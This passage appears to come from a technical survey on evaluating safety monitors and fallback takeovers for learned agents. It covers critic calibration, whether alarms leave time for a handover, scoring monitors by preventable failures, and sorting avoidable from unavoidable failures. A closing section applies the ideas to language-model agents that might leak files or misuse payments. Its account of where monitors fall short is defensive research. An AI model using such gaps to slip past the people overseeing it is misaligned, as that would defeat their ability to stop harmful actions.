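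TAIL-Safe shows that a critic can distinguish safe from unsafe states well and still be poorly calibrated. The critic's AUROC is 99.3%, which means that a random unsafe state almost always gets a worse score than a random safe one. But the reported calibration error is 0.37, an average gap of 37 percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies. Ahmed and Begum call this reasonable. It may be acceptable for an alarm that only depends on whether Q is above zero, but the values are too inaccurate for applying a 1% tolerance. Their simulator was also too optimistic about contact, predicting success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

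Disagreement between trained policies is a poor substitute for a critic. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of the robot policy and used the differences between their actions as a warning signal. The signal's AUROC was 0.525, barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

Averaging or retesting does not remove a critic's systematic errors. With rollouts, an evaluator can repeat a lucky test with new random numbers, but a network gives the same wrong value each time. As a precaution, Wagener and colleagues trained two networks and used the more pessimistic result. When a system has critics for several fallbacks, picking the fallback with the lowest predicted risk has the opposite effect, because it favours whichever critic underestimates risk the most.

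A critic can also become outdated. If developers retrain μ, the takeover risk changes in every state where the new policy behaves differently. If they retrain only π, the true takeover risk in each state stays the same, but the agent may reach states that the critic has never seen. A critic for π needs retraining only if π has changed. When π resumes after a short rescue, as in TAIL-Safe, it is part of the intervention policy, so retraining π also changes the takeover risk.

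Lin and colleagues deal with changes in π by regularly letting it run without help. If π makes enough progress and stays close enough to a demonstrated path, the program lengthens the next unassisted runs. It shortens them after large deviations or safety failures. These runs show how π currently performs, but not whether a late takeover would work. The experiments also do not isolate how much the runs contribute.

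### Checking a critic against rollouts

Branching rollouts measure takeover risk directly, so they provide a suitable test:

1. Run the current version of π in new episodes that the critic has not seen in training, and save the states.
2. Compute the critic's prediction for each state and group the states by predicted risk, with narrow groups near the tolerance.
3. Restore states from each group, let μ take over and record whether the event happens.
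4. Compare the observed frequency in each group with the average prediction.

Testing states with similar predicted risk as a group takes far fewer rollouts than testing each one separately. Suppose an evaluator takes 300 states from different episodes, all with a predicted risk just below 1%, and runs one takeover from each. If no takeover fails, the earlier 1% bound applies to the group's average risk, whereas 300 rollouts from one state would test only that state. However, the bound doesn't apply to each state, because the average would also be 1% if takeovers always failed in 3 states and never in the rest.

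The evaluator should therefore also compare the critic's last safe step with the one found by rollouts in each failed episode, and count early and late errors separately. If the critic is five steps early in half the episodes and five steps late in the other half, its average error is zero, but a system that waits until the critic's last safe step would take over too late in half of them.

If takeovers fail too often in states that the critic accepts, developers can lower its threshold and test it again on new episodes. They can also use the critic only to suggest where the deadline might be, then use rollouts to determine it. However, if the critic learned from an inaccurate simulator, rollouts in that simulator will confirm its mistakes, and only takeovers on the real system can reveal them.

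## Do alarms come early enough to prevent the failure?

Many monitors only predict whether the tested policy will fail. A human supervisor, an emergency stop or a backup controller must then take over to prevent the failure. Because the takeover takes time, a monitor can predict every failure correctly and still raise each alarm too late.

### The timing condition

Suppose the monitor raises its alarm at step a, and the intervention policy takes control after a handover delay of d steps, during which the tested policy keeps acting. The takeover can succeed only if

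a + d ≤ t*

Counted back from the event, the same condition is

t_e − a ≥ (t_e − t*) + d

The warning time therefore has to be at least as long as the lead time plus the handover delay.

In the car example, the impact comes at step 30 and the last safe step for braking at 8 m/s² is 17. With a handover delay of 0.5 s, or 5 steps, the alarm has to come by step 12. The table compares three monitors that predict every crash and never raise a false alarm:

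| Alarm | Warning before impact | Takeover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 2.0 s | Step 15 | Car stops 5 m before the obstacle |
| Step 14 | 1.6 s | Step 19 | Impact at 6.9 m/s |
| Step 20 | 1.0 s | Step 25 | Impact at 15.5 m/s |

All three monitors have perfect accuracy, but only the first prevents the crash. The second raises its alarm before step 17, but the delay uses up the remaining time. If the brakes provide only 4 m/s², t* is 4 and the alarm would have to come at step −1, before the episode begins, so no monitor could prevent the crash with this fallback.

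The evaluator must count the delay only once. If the intervention policy already includes it, as in the earlier table where the last safe step was 12, d is 0.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a rescue when a takeover can fail at one step but work at a later one. For the walking robot, t* is 4, but if an alarm came at step 2 and the handover took one step, the robot would freeze in mid-stride at step 3 and fall. The exact requirement is q(a + d) ≤ δ. An evaluator can check this by restoring the state at the alarm, letting the tested policy act for d steps, and then handing over to the intervention policy.

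### Early warnings without a deadline

Developers usually aim for early, accurate alarms without asking whether a rescue is still possible. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a monitor for robot arms, aims to detect failures as early as possible with few false alarms. Its risk label rises linearly from 0 at the start of a failed training episode to 1 at the end. For the car, this label would reach 0.5 at step 15 however good the brakes are. An alarm at 0.5 would be early enough if the car braked immediately at 8 m/s², but too late with the half-second delay.

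The monitor in *ActProbe* (2026) checks the actions a robot policy outputs for warning signs and raises alerts before the failure is visible. This is useful, but the alerts may still be too late, because a failure can become unavoidable before anything looks wrong.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) measured how early a monitor can predict safety violations by deep reinforcement-learning agents, which choose actions using neural networks. The monitor reads the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each available action. It groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the agent has visited during the episode. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this record to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence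 interval for this probability reaches 50%.

They tested it on 1,000 episodes in each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | Steps left at the alarm: average (range) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Cart leaves its permitted range | 99 of 99 | 104.5 (67–164) | 11 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 74.2 (57–80) | 2 |
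| Motorway driving | Collision | 40 of 59 | 3.1 (1–11) | 46 |

Zolfagharian and colleagues conclude that alarms in the hill task leave ample time to start safety mechanisms, and they draw similar conclusions for the other two tasks. In the motorway task, an average of 45% of the episode remained when the alarm was raised, but that was only about three steps. The motorway monitor also raised more false alarms than correct ones.

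Every episode ran to its end after the alarm, so no safety mechanism took over. The experiment therefore measured the warning time, t_e − a, but not the lead time or the handover delay. In one hill episode, the car rolls down the right-hand slope and picks up too much speed to stop before the left border. The last safe point in this episode clearly came well before the violation, but the evaluation did not locate it, so we cannot tell whether the alarm came in time. A follow-up test would need takeovers from only 271 alarm states, one for each correct prediction.

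### Scoring alarms against a deadline

Shangguan and colleagues measure the latest time, t_stop, at which an emergency stop still keeps the box from falling off their robot's tray. They find it by binary search, repeating each failed movement with the stop at different times, both in simulation and on the real robot. They then train the monitor to output a risk of 0.5 at t_stop and 1 when the box falls. They count an alarm after t_stop as an error, even though the box does fall.

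In simulation, one version of the monitor reached 99.5% precision (the share of alarms that were correct and in time) and 99.5% recall. Its correct alarms came, on average, 92% of the way to t_stop. On the real robot, the most precise version had 94% precision and 98.5% recall. The comparison detectors flagged every run as a failure, so they caught all the real failures but would also have stopped every successful run.

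Shangguan and colleagues count a late alarm as a false positive, so lateness lowers precision but not recall. If a monitor detects all 100 drops but half of its alarms come too late, its recall is still 100%, although it could prevent only 50 of them. Their timeliness score is also highest for an alarm exactly at t_stop, which leaves no time for a handover. If t_stop is 0.7 s into a movement, an alarm at 93% of that time comes 0.05 s before t_stop, which is less than two frames of the robot's 30-frames-per-second cameras.

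*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the handover delay in its test of whether an alarm is timely. The robot policy commits to up to 50 actions at a time. While the robot carries them out, the monitor predicts what the cameras should see and raises an alarm if the actual images differ too much. The policy then rewrites the remaining actions, and this delay lasts three control steps, or about 0.3 s. An alarm counts as timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and the new actions start before the irreversibility time, when the last of the tested repairs stops working. Requiring the alarm to come after the disturbance begins prevents a monitor from scoring well by raising an alarm at the start of every episode.

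In one experiment, a robot performed simulated household tasks with disturbances, such as a push to an object or to the robot's base. The monitor gave a timely alarm in 77.9% of the episodes that would have failed and an unnecessary alarm in 4.8% of successful episodes. Without information about the planned actions, the rate of timely alarms was only 48.6%.

However, a single repair from the alarm state rescued only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed. Before the irreversibility time, at least one of the tested repairs can still work at some step, but the one the robot uses may fail. A high share of timely alarms therefore shows that there were opportunities for rescue, but measuring how many the robot can use requires a separate test.

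### RESCUE: alarms and interventions together

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested monitors together with the interventions they trigger. Their method, RESCUE, produced the robot-arm results in earlier sections. They used two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds variations such as sensor noise. The main tests covered 481 variants of ten basic tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 variants and π0.5 on 55.

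Two further conditions weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions in the original episodes. Across all conditions, 262 of the 1,562 recorded episodes failed. In the 128,340 branches, random disturbances (σ = 0.05) altered the policy's six arm-movement commands, but not the gripper command or the scripted recovery. The recoverability horizon is again the last checkpoint with an estimated success rate of at least τ = 0.5.

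| Policy and tasks | Failures | With a horizon if the policy continues | With a horizon after scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 (median step 44) | 33 (median step 64) |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 (median step 90) | 25 (median step 70) |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise of 0.2, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise of 0.3, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

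In the first row, the 14 horizons under continuation came a median of 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp the object. In episodes where the robot later dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that waits for a visible drop would typically raise its alarm too late. But the 34-step median comes from at most 14 episodes, and it excludes the 52 failures without a horizon, in which no alarm could have come in time.

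Step 44 is the last checkpoint at which the policy itself still had about an even chance of success. It is also not the deadline for a real takeover, because nothing takes over when the policy continues. In the 13 failures with a horizon under both interventions, the horizon was a median of 40 steps later with the scripted recovery than with the policy continuing, though in two of them it was earlier. The script may still have worked after the drop in some episodes.

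Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also replayed 61 of the 66 failures without the random disturbances. Continuing the policy never succeeded, as expected of an exact replay. Continuing therefore sometimes succeeded in the main test because the disturbances nudged the robot out of its failing routine.

The scripted recovery succeeded from at least one checkpoint in 31 of these 61 failures, so its benefit did not depend on the added disturbances. However, each success shows only that the recovery works under one exact set of conditions. Each failure had about 28 checkpoints, and one lucky success was enough to count it among the 31. The replays also do not show whether the script's particular movements mattered or whether any interruption would have helped.

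### How late were the alarms?

The researchers tested four kinds of monitor. The first counts the checkpoints since the robot's hand last moved more than 1 cm between checkpoints. The second measures how abruptly the commanded movements change. For π0.5, whose actions are partly random, the third measures how much eight sampled actions differ. The fourth, modelled on a detector called SAFE, applies small neural networks to OpenVLA-OFT's internal representations. The researchers set each alarm threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful validation episodes.

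In failures that had both an alarm and a horizon under continuation, every monitor's alarm came after the horizon more than half the time. However, the horizon often came so early that a late alarm was likely anyway. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, an alarm at a random time would have come after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable failures. On LIBERO-Plus, the timing of the SAFE-style monitors was within the range expected from random alarms.

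The movement monitor detected 88% of the OpenVLA-OFT failures on LIBERO-Plus, and its alarm came at step 133 on average. With scripted recovery, the median horizon was step 64. The gap is large, although the two figures cover different sets of failures because about half had no horizon with that recovery. The monitor's alarms come late because it has to wait until the robot has been stuck for some time.

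Detection accuracy was especially misleading here because every failure was a timeout, while successful episodes usually ended much earlier. A score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted it to the early part of each task.

### When is a late alarm still useful?

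If a failure only wastes time, a late alarm can still help by ending a hopeless attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether it is worth stopping the robot at the alarm, resetting the scene and trying again. They counted a reset as 1 unit and a successful episode of median length as 0.1 units. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the movement monitor stopped detected failures 87 steps early on average, which saved about 0.09 units per failure. A false alarm added about 1.24 units, because the robot had to start again. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones.

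Only 13.7% of these episodes failed, so the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 1.01% or lower to break even. Its rate on new episodes was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would need a rate of 3.32% or lower. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new episodes.

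Starting the scripted recovery instead of resetting reduced the overhead by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Still, in the main tests, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of episodes, a SAFE-style monitor saved only about 0.04 resets per completed task. The failure rate also matters for language-model agents. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interventions do net harm if failures are too rare.

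These results depend on penalties the researchers chose, in a simulator where failures damage nothing. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would be worth many false alarms. Stopping after the last safe point would save some time but not prevent the injury.

### Scoring monitors by preventable failures

A fair score first separates the failures that the intervention policy could have prevented from those it could not. Suppose an evaluator finds the last safe intervention point in 100 failures and compares it with the alarm time plus the handover delay:

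| | Takeover in time | Takeover too late | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last safe point exists (60 failures) | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| No last safe point (40 failures) | – | 38 | 2 |

The monitor detected 92 of the 100 failures, so its ordinary recall is 92%. But its alarms came early enough to prevent only 24 of the 60 preventable failures, or 40%. A better fallback could raise the number of timely takeovers without any change to the monitor.

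The score also has to include the harm from unnecessary takeovers. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed reporting a monitor's safety benefit, the danger that remains despite it, and how much it reduces the system's normal performance. In the example, the benefit is at most 24 prevented failures and the remaining danger is at least 76 failures. The performance loss has to be measured on successful episodes, by letting the intervention policy take over at each false alarm and counting how many of those episodes then fail or take longer.

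The most direct test is to run the whole system with the monitor and the intervention switched on. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports such a test of a simple method that, after an alarm, retraces the robot arm's recent movements and lets the policy try again. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, the method reduced the failure rates of three vision-language-action policies by 19–48%. Many of its alarms must therefore have come early enough for a retry to work, even though retracing the arm's path does not put moved objects back. An evaluator would still need to sort the remaining failures as in the table to find out why they happened.

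## Which failures could the agent have avoided?

A failure counts against the tested policy only if the policy faced a state from which different behaviour could have prevented it. If a test starts with a car already too close to an obstacle to avoid it, developers learn nothing about the policy from the crash. Automated test generators can produce many such cases, for example by steering another car into the tested one at the last moment. Developers then have to separate these cases from the failures they can fix.

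### Three ways to lose an episode

Suppose an evaluator knows the takeover risk for the best possible policy at every step of a failed episode. The point of no return then sorts the failure into one of three groups:

- The episode was lost from the start if no step before the event has a risk within the tolerance.
- The agent lost it through its own action if there was a last safe step and the action it took there was too risky.
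- An outside change lost it if the agent's action at the last safe step was acceptable, but something unlikely happened next.

To tell an agent's mistake from an outside change, the evaluator needs the risk after the agent has chosen action a but before the outcome is known:

q_all(s, a) = E[q_all at the next state] when the agent takes action a in state s

If this value is above δ at the last safe step, the agent took too much risk, because an action within the tolerance was available. If it is at most δ, the agent was unlucky.

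For example, suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s on an empty road. At step 10, a tree falls across the whole road 20 m ahead, but the car needs 25 m to stop. At step 9, the chance of a tree falling was perhaps one in a million, so driving on was acceptable. The last safe step is 9, and the crash belongs in the third group.

Rollouts can show whether the agent could have avoided a failure only if the evaluator draws fresh noise for each one. Suppose a tree fell in front of a car at step 10, and the car had to start braking by step 7 to stop before it. If the evaluator replays the original noise, the tree falls at step 10 every time. The evaluator would then blame the agent for driving on at step 7, when nobody could have known the tree would fall.

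In practice, the evaluator usually has only a few intervention policies, so a failure that none of them prevents may still have been avoidable.

### Rewinding crashes in simulated traffic

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, sorted a driving planner's crashes in this way. The planner was a rule-based program that adjusts its car's speed to the vehicles around it. The car shared an intersection with two others driven by reinforcement-learning policies. After each crash, the researchers rewound the simulation by 2.0 s, based on human reaction times, and restarted it with a change to the tested car. The other cars' policies kept running, so those cars could react to what the tested car did differently.

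The study defines avoidable failures in two ways. A failure is "planner-specific avoidable" if the same planner avoids it with different settings. The three settings control how strongly the car brakes and the widest and narrowest angles in which it watches for other vehicles. For each crash, a search program tried 100 combinations of these settings.

A failure is "generic avoidable" if a separate safety policy, called the "greedy-safe policy", avoids it. This policy uses a threat function, which gives the probability of failure if the car takes action a now and then follows a baseline policy η. The threat function is the safety critic C(s, a) with η in place of the intervention policy. In the experiments, η drove at random, and neural networks approximated the threat function. At each step, the greedy-safe policy sampled 30 actions and took the one with the lowest threat, so it steered toward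 situations that even a random driver would probably survive. Such a policy can drive far better than η because it chooses again at every step, but it may miss an escape that requires several precise actions in a row.

Nishiyama and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations for each row of the table. They tried the greedy-safe policy only on crashes that the search for new settings had not avoided.

| Scene | Behaviour of other cars | Failures | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by greedy-safe policy | Not avoided |
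|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 failures, 377 (74%) were avoidable under one of the two definitions. New settings were enough to avoid 241 (47%), and the greedy-safe policy avoided another 136 (27%). The remaining 134 (26%) include a group in which another car left its course and drove straight at the tested car. The share that neither method avoided ranged from 10% to 48% across rows, so the overall 74% depends heavily on the choice of tests.

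In one avoidable crash, the car ahead stopped at a corner. The planner braked at first, but then accelerated again and hit the stopped car because the angle it was monitoring had become too narrow. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues note that it could affect the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

The fixed rewind tests only one step, so it can misclassify failures with a long lead time. In the braking example with the weaker brakes, the last safe step is 4 and the crash comes at step 30. Rewinding by 2 s returns to step 10, where braking can no longer prevent the crash, so the crash would count as unavoidable.

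The first definition also makes it easy to count a crash as one the planner could have avoided, because the search tries up to 100 combinations of settings on the same crash and needs only one that works. Different crashes may need different settings, so there may be no single combination that avoids all 241.

### Putting the agent on the edge of danger

An evaluator can also look for dangerous states first and then place the agent in them. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* with agents that play *Super Mario Bros.* They call a state "bad" if every policy eventually fails from it with probability 1. A "boundary state" is not bad but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. This definition of "bad" corresponds to an extremely loose tolerance, because it excludes a state from which even the best policy fails 99% of the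 time.

A depth-first search finds the boundary states. It tries an action, moves to the next state and continues from there until it reaches a failure or the goal. After a failure, it goes back one step and tries a different action. If every action from a state has failed, it goes back further. When it reaches the goal, the path without its dead ends is the "reference trace". The boundary states are the states on this path from which the search entered a dead end.

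Suppose Mario has to jump over a pit. If the search first runs into the pit, it goes back one step at a time until it finds a position from which Mario can jump across. This is the same as a backward scan for the last safe step.

If outcomes are random, the search repeats each action to see all its possible results. To observe an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22 repetitions, rounded up.

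In the simplest test, the program replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. The agent fails if it loses a life within the next 40 steps. In a second set of tests, the program hands over control slightly before or after the boundary state. In a third set, it starts k steps before the boundary state and tries every combination of k actions before handing over control.

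In the simplest test, the agent with the most moves to choose from failed in about 38% of runs. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed in 10%. Handing over slightly earlier or later revealed failures at two boundary states where the simplest test had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster.

If the game is deterministic, the agent could have avoided any failure in the simplest test, because the rest of the reference trace leads from the boundary state to the goal. The third set of tests is harder to interpret because some of its action combinations may take Mario into a bad state before the agent gets control, and a failure from there is not the agent's fault.

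The agent may also never reach a boundary state in its own play. A failure from such a state reveals a weakness, but the evaluator still has to check whether the agent gets into similar situations by itself. The search used only the two moves to the right, so it may have classified a state as a dead end when running left would have saved Mario.

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) criticise relying on a single reference trace. Such a trace may be hard to find in a complex task, and its boundary states may not cover all the dangerous situations. For instance, if Mario can take an upper or a lower route, a trace along the upper one leaves the dangers of the lower one untested. They also point out that repeating every action takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

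Their further claim that the method works only for agents with random policies seems mistaken, since a deterministic agent can also take over from a boundary state. Their own method, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes in which the agent fails, repeatedly changing and recombining earlier ones. It isn't limited to one trace, but it doesn't check whether the failures were avoidable.

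### Deciding exactly whether a safe policy existed

If the evaluator has a complete model of the environment, a program can decide whether any policy could have prevented the failure. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to the states that a learned policy visits on its way to a failure. The researchers call a state safe if some policy starting there can avoid failure whatever happens. A "bug" is a safe state from which the tested policy can nevertheless fail. A "fault" is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

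In one example, a car accelerates towards a wall. If it turned a corner 27 steps earlier, its state at the corner is also a bug, because a different policy could have avoided the wall from there. But turning the corner is not a fault if the car could still avoid the wall afterwards.

If a run was not lost from the start, its last safe state is the point of no return with δ = 0 and no time limit. The decision made there is a fault. The same run can contain earlier faults, because a lucky outcome may bring the system back to safety. Jain and colleagues' program checks the run backwards and reuses earlier results to save time.

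The program can also restrict the search to policies that differ from the tested one in at most r decisions. If it finds a safe policy with r = 1, changing a single decision makes the tested policy safe from that state.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use the following value function:

V(s) = 1 if s is a failure state

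V(s) = min over actions of max over outcomes of V(next state) otherwise

The calculation starts with V = 0 for every non-failure state and repeats until the values stop changing. A final value of 0 means the state is safe. The recursion is like the earlier one for random outcomes, except that it uses the worst outcome of each action instead of the average.

Computing V for every state is usually impractical, so Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms that answer the question for one state at a time:

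- TarjanSafe, the best performer in Jain and colleagues' study, searches forwards until it has a policy whose every possible outcome is safe. A loop that never reaches a failure counts as safe. It often examines only a small part of the state space, but it may visit the same states many times by different routes.
- Prop-U works backwards from the failure states. It marks a state as unsafe if every action there can lead to a state already marked. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of transitions, but the tasks have so many failure states that it runs out of memory.
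- iPI, the new algorithm, starts with a candidate policy and checks the states it can reach. If every action in a state can lead to a known unsafe state, it marks that state as unsafe and changes the policy to avoid it. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so there cannot be more passes than states.

To show how slow TarjanSafe can become, Schmalz and Jain constructed a task with d layers, 2d + 2 states and 2^d routes through them. With 30 layers, the task has only 62 states but more than a billion routes, and the algorithm has to follow all of them. Their theorem gives a worst-case running time of at least 2^m for m actions. The example has 2d + 2 actions, so it shows growth of only about 2^(m/2), which is still exponential. iPI's worst-case running time is polynomial, at most proportional to b·m·n, where n is the number of states and b is the largest number of outcomes an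 action can have.

The experiments covered states visited by neural-network policies, in planning and control tasks with up to 80 integer variables. For almost all of these states, iPI decided within a second whether they were safe. TarjanSafe was about as fast on the older tasks, but iPI scaled exponentially better on safe states in a version of the game *Flappy Bird* where the bird has to fly through the same obstacles forever. On unsafe states, the two were similarly fast.

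These methods need a model that contains every possible outcome of every action, and such models are rarely available for robots or road traffic. They also ignore probabilities. If the model includes the falling tree, a car at 20 m/s is in an unsafe state whenever a tree could fall just ahead, however unlikely that is. An episode that ends in such a crash then counts as lost from the start, even though the crash was bad luck.

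In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues suggest allowing a small probability of failure. A fault would then be a decision after which no policy can keep the risk within the allowed limit. This matches the point of no return with δ above zero. They leave the search for such faults to future work.

They also tested whether finding faults helps improve a policy. Their program finds faults, changes the policy's decisions in those states as little as possible, and repeats. In almost all the tasks, the policy became unsafe from far fewer starting states, and it reached the goal at least as often as before.

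### Harm compared with a default policy

So far, a failure has been either avoidable or not. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, measure how much worse the tested policy did than a default policy μ would have done in the same circumstances. In simplified form, their counterfactual harm at step t is

harm(s_t) = E[max(0, v_π − v_μ)]

Here v_π is the worst safety violation after step t under the tested policy, and v_μ is the worst violation if μ takes over at step t and the same random events occur. If μ stays safe, v_μ is zero.

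If the violation in the braking example is the impact speed, the harm is the full 20 m/s up to step 17, because braking by then would have prevented the impact. The harm then falls to 16 m/s at step 18, 4.5 m/s at step 25 and 0.8 m/s at step 29. The last safe intervention point is still step 17, but harm also reflects how much a late takeover would have reduced the impact speed.

Both policies need to be compared on the same random events because a policy can cause harm even when its average violations equal μ's. Suppose the tested policy always crashes on wet days and never on dry days, μ does the opposite, and both kinds of day are equally common. Both policies crash half the time, so their average violations are equal. On wet days, however, the tested policy causes a crash that μ would have avoided. If a crash counts as a violation of 1, the harm averaged over all days is 0.5.

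Vaskov and colleagues use harm to train agents, penalising only violations that μ would have avoided or made less severe. A common training method instead increases the penalty for violations until they stop. If some starting states are already lost, violations never stop, so the penalty keeps growing and makes learning unstable.

They tested it in two simulations with 20,000 starting states each. In the first, a small rover drove through a U-shaped corridor with unknown friction, and μ braked while steering towards the middle. In the second, a lorry parked its trailer, and μ braked without turning the wheel. The table shows how often the agent stayed safe where μ would have, and how often it caused harm.

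| Training method | Rover: stayed safe where μ would have | Rover: caused harm | Lorry: stayed safe where μ would have | Lorry: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Penalty for the probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Eight methods without counterfactual harm | 93–98% | 3–10% | 80–94% | 14–23% |

In each task, a different harm-based version had the lowest rate of harm, and the other version was no better than some of the competing methods.

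If the default policy μ is weak, the agent can be assigned zero harm for a crash it could have avoided. This happens when μ would have crashed just as badly, even if another policy would have avoided the crash. In the lorry task, the learned policies avoided some collisions that μ would not have, which Vaskov and colleagues attribute partly to the limits of μ.

### When the mistake came much earlier

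If a takeover at step t would have prevented the failure, the failure was still avoidable then, but the agent's next action did not necessarily cause it. In the corner example, a takeover at the corner would have prevented the crash, even though turning the corner was harmless.

The inference looks safer at the last safe step, because the takeover works there but not one step later. The action in between lost the last chance to prevent the failure, but the mistake that led to it may have been made much earlier.

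Suppose the tested policy in the braking example has a memory. At step 2, it mistakes the obstacle for a shadow, and from then on it ignores it. Braking still works at step 17, so that is the last safe intervention point. But the car drives on at step 17 for the same reason as at step 3. An evaluator can find the mistake by comparing the takeover with smaller changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
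| Braking takes over at step 17 | Car stops 1 m before the obstacle |
| Car brakes only at step 17, then the tested policy resumes | Impact at 19.2 m/s |
| Evaluator corrects the memory at step 2 | Tested policy brakes in time |

The last row assumes that the policy brakes properly for obstacles it recognises. A developer who looked only at step 17 might train the car to brake later in the approach and leave the faulty recognition unfixed. The third test requires read and write access to the policy's memory. Language-model agents can also act on a false assumption many steps after making it.

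The position of the last safe step can also mislead when risk builds gradually. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.1. An action at step 3 raises the takeover risk from 0 to 0.09, and another at step 15 raises it from 0.09 to 0.11. The last safe step is 15, although the action at step 3 added more than four times as much risk. The evaluator should look at how much each action raised the risk, as well as where the risk crossed the tolerance.

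An agent's earlier choice can matter even when an outside change makes failure unavoidable. At 10 m/s, the car needs only 6.25 m to stop, so it could have braked for a tree that fell 20 m ahead. If it had sped up from 10 to 20 m/s a minute earlier, it could not have stopped in time. Falling trees are so rare that the risk stayed within the tolerance throughout, so the crash still counts as caused by the tree under this sorting. Whether speeding up was a mistake depends on a separate standard, such as the speed limit.

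## What is the last safe point for a language-model agent?

At each step, a language-model agent reads the record of the task so far and calls a tool to take an action, such as clicking a link, changing a database entry or sending an email. The last safe intervention point has the same definition for these agents, but the evaluator has to specify whether it refers to task failure or a safety-critical event. Task failure means that the agent does not do what the user asked, while a safety-critical event is actual harm, such as a leaked customer file or a payment from the wrong account. Either can happen without the other, since an agent may give up halfway without harming anyone, or complete its task but pay a bill twice along the way.

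### Refusals, rollbacks and corrected actions

An intervention policy that refuses every further action prevents any harm that the agent still has to carry out itself. If the harm is sending one email, a refusal works up to the step where the agent proposes to send it, so the lead time is a single step. If the agent schedules the email for later, the last safe point for a refusal is the scheduling step. After that, someone has to cancel the email.

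To prevent task failure, the intervention policy can undo the last action and let the agent try again (a rollback), replace one action with a better one, or hand the rest of the task to a more capable model. A refusal cannot prevent task failure, because it leaves the task unfinished.

A rollback can only undo reversible effects, so an evaluator can restore a test database but can't unsend an email. Even in test environments, restoration sometimes fails. *SecondChance* resumes agents from saved states and checks each state before the agent acts, for example by comparing database values. It excluded 15 candidate states from its customer-service tasks because they failed this check.

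Steps also vary in size, from a single click to a block of code that makes many tool calls. If one block copies a customer file and emails it, a monitor that acts only between steps cannot intervene between those two actions. The time per step varies too. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a small web agent took a median of 6.1 s per step and the large model that trained it took 12.8 s. A lead time of three steps would give a supervisor about 18 s with the small agent and 38 s with the large model, so it helps to report lead times in seconds as well as steps.

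### The first fatal step

The first fatal step is the point of no return for task failure: after it, no agent can finish the task within the step budget. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* proves that every failed episode has exactly one such step under four assumptions:

- Each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.
- The agent has a fixed budget of steps.
- The environment awards success or failure once, at the end.
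- The task was solvable at the start.

The proof uses the argument that makes binary search valid for the best possible policy. The paper counts actions from 1, so if action f is fatal, the agent took it from state s_(f−1). A takeover at s_(f−1) replaces the fatal action and can still succeed, which gives

t*(all) = f − 1

The first fatal step is therefore numbered one higher than the last safe intervention point for the best possible policy, although both refer to the same decision.

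When an agent has a limited action budget, the first fatal step can come long after the behaviour that caused the failure. Suppose an agent has 30 actions and only reloads the same page from action 10 onwards. If the shortest solution from that page takes 6 actions, the task is still solvable after 24 actions. The first fatal step is therefore action 25, 15 actions after the agent got stuck.

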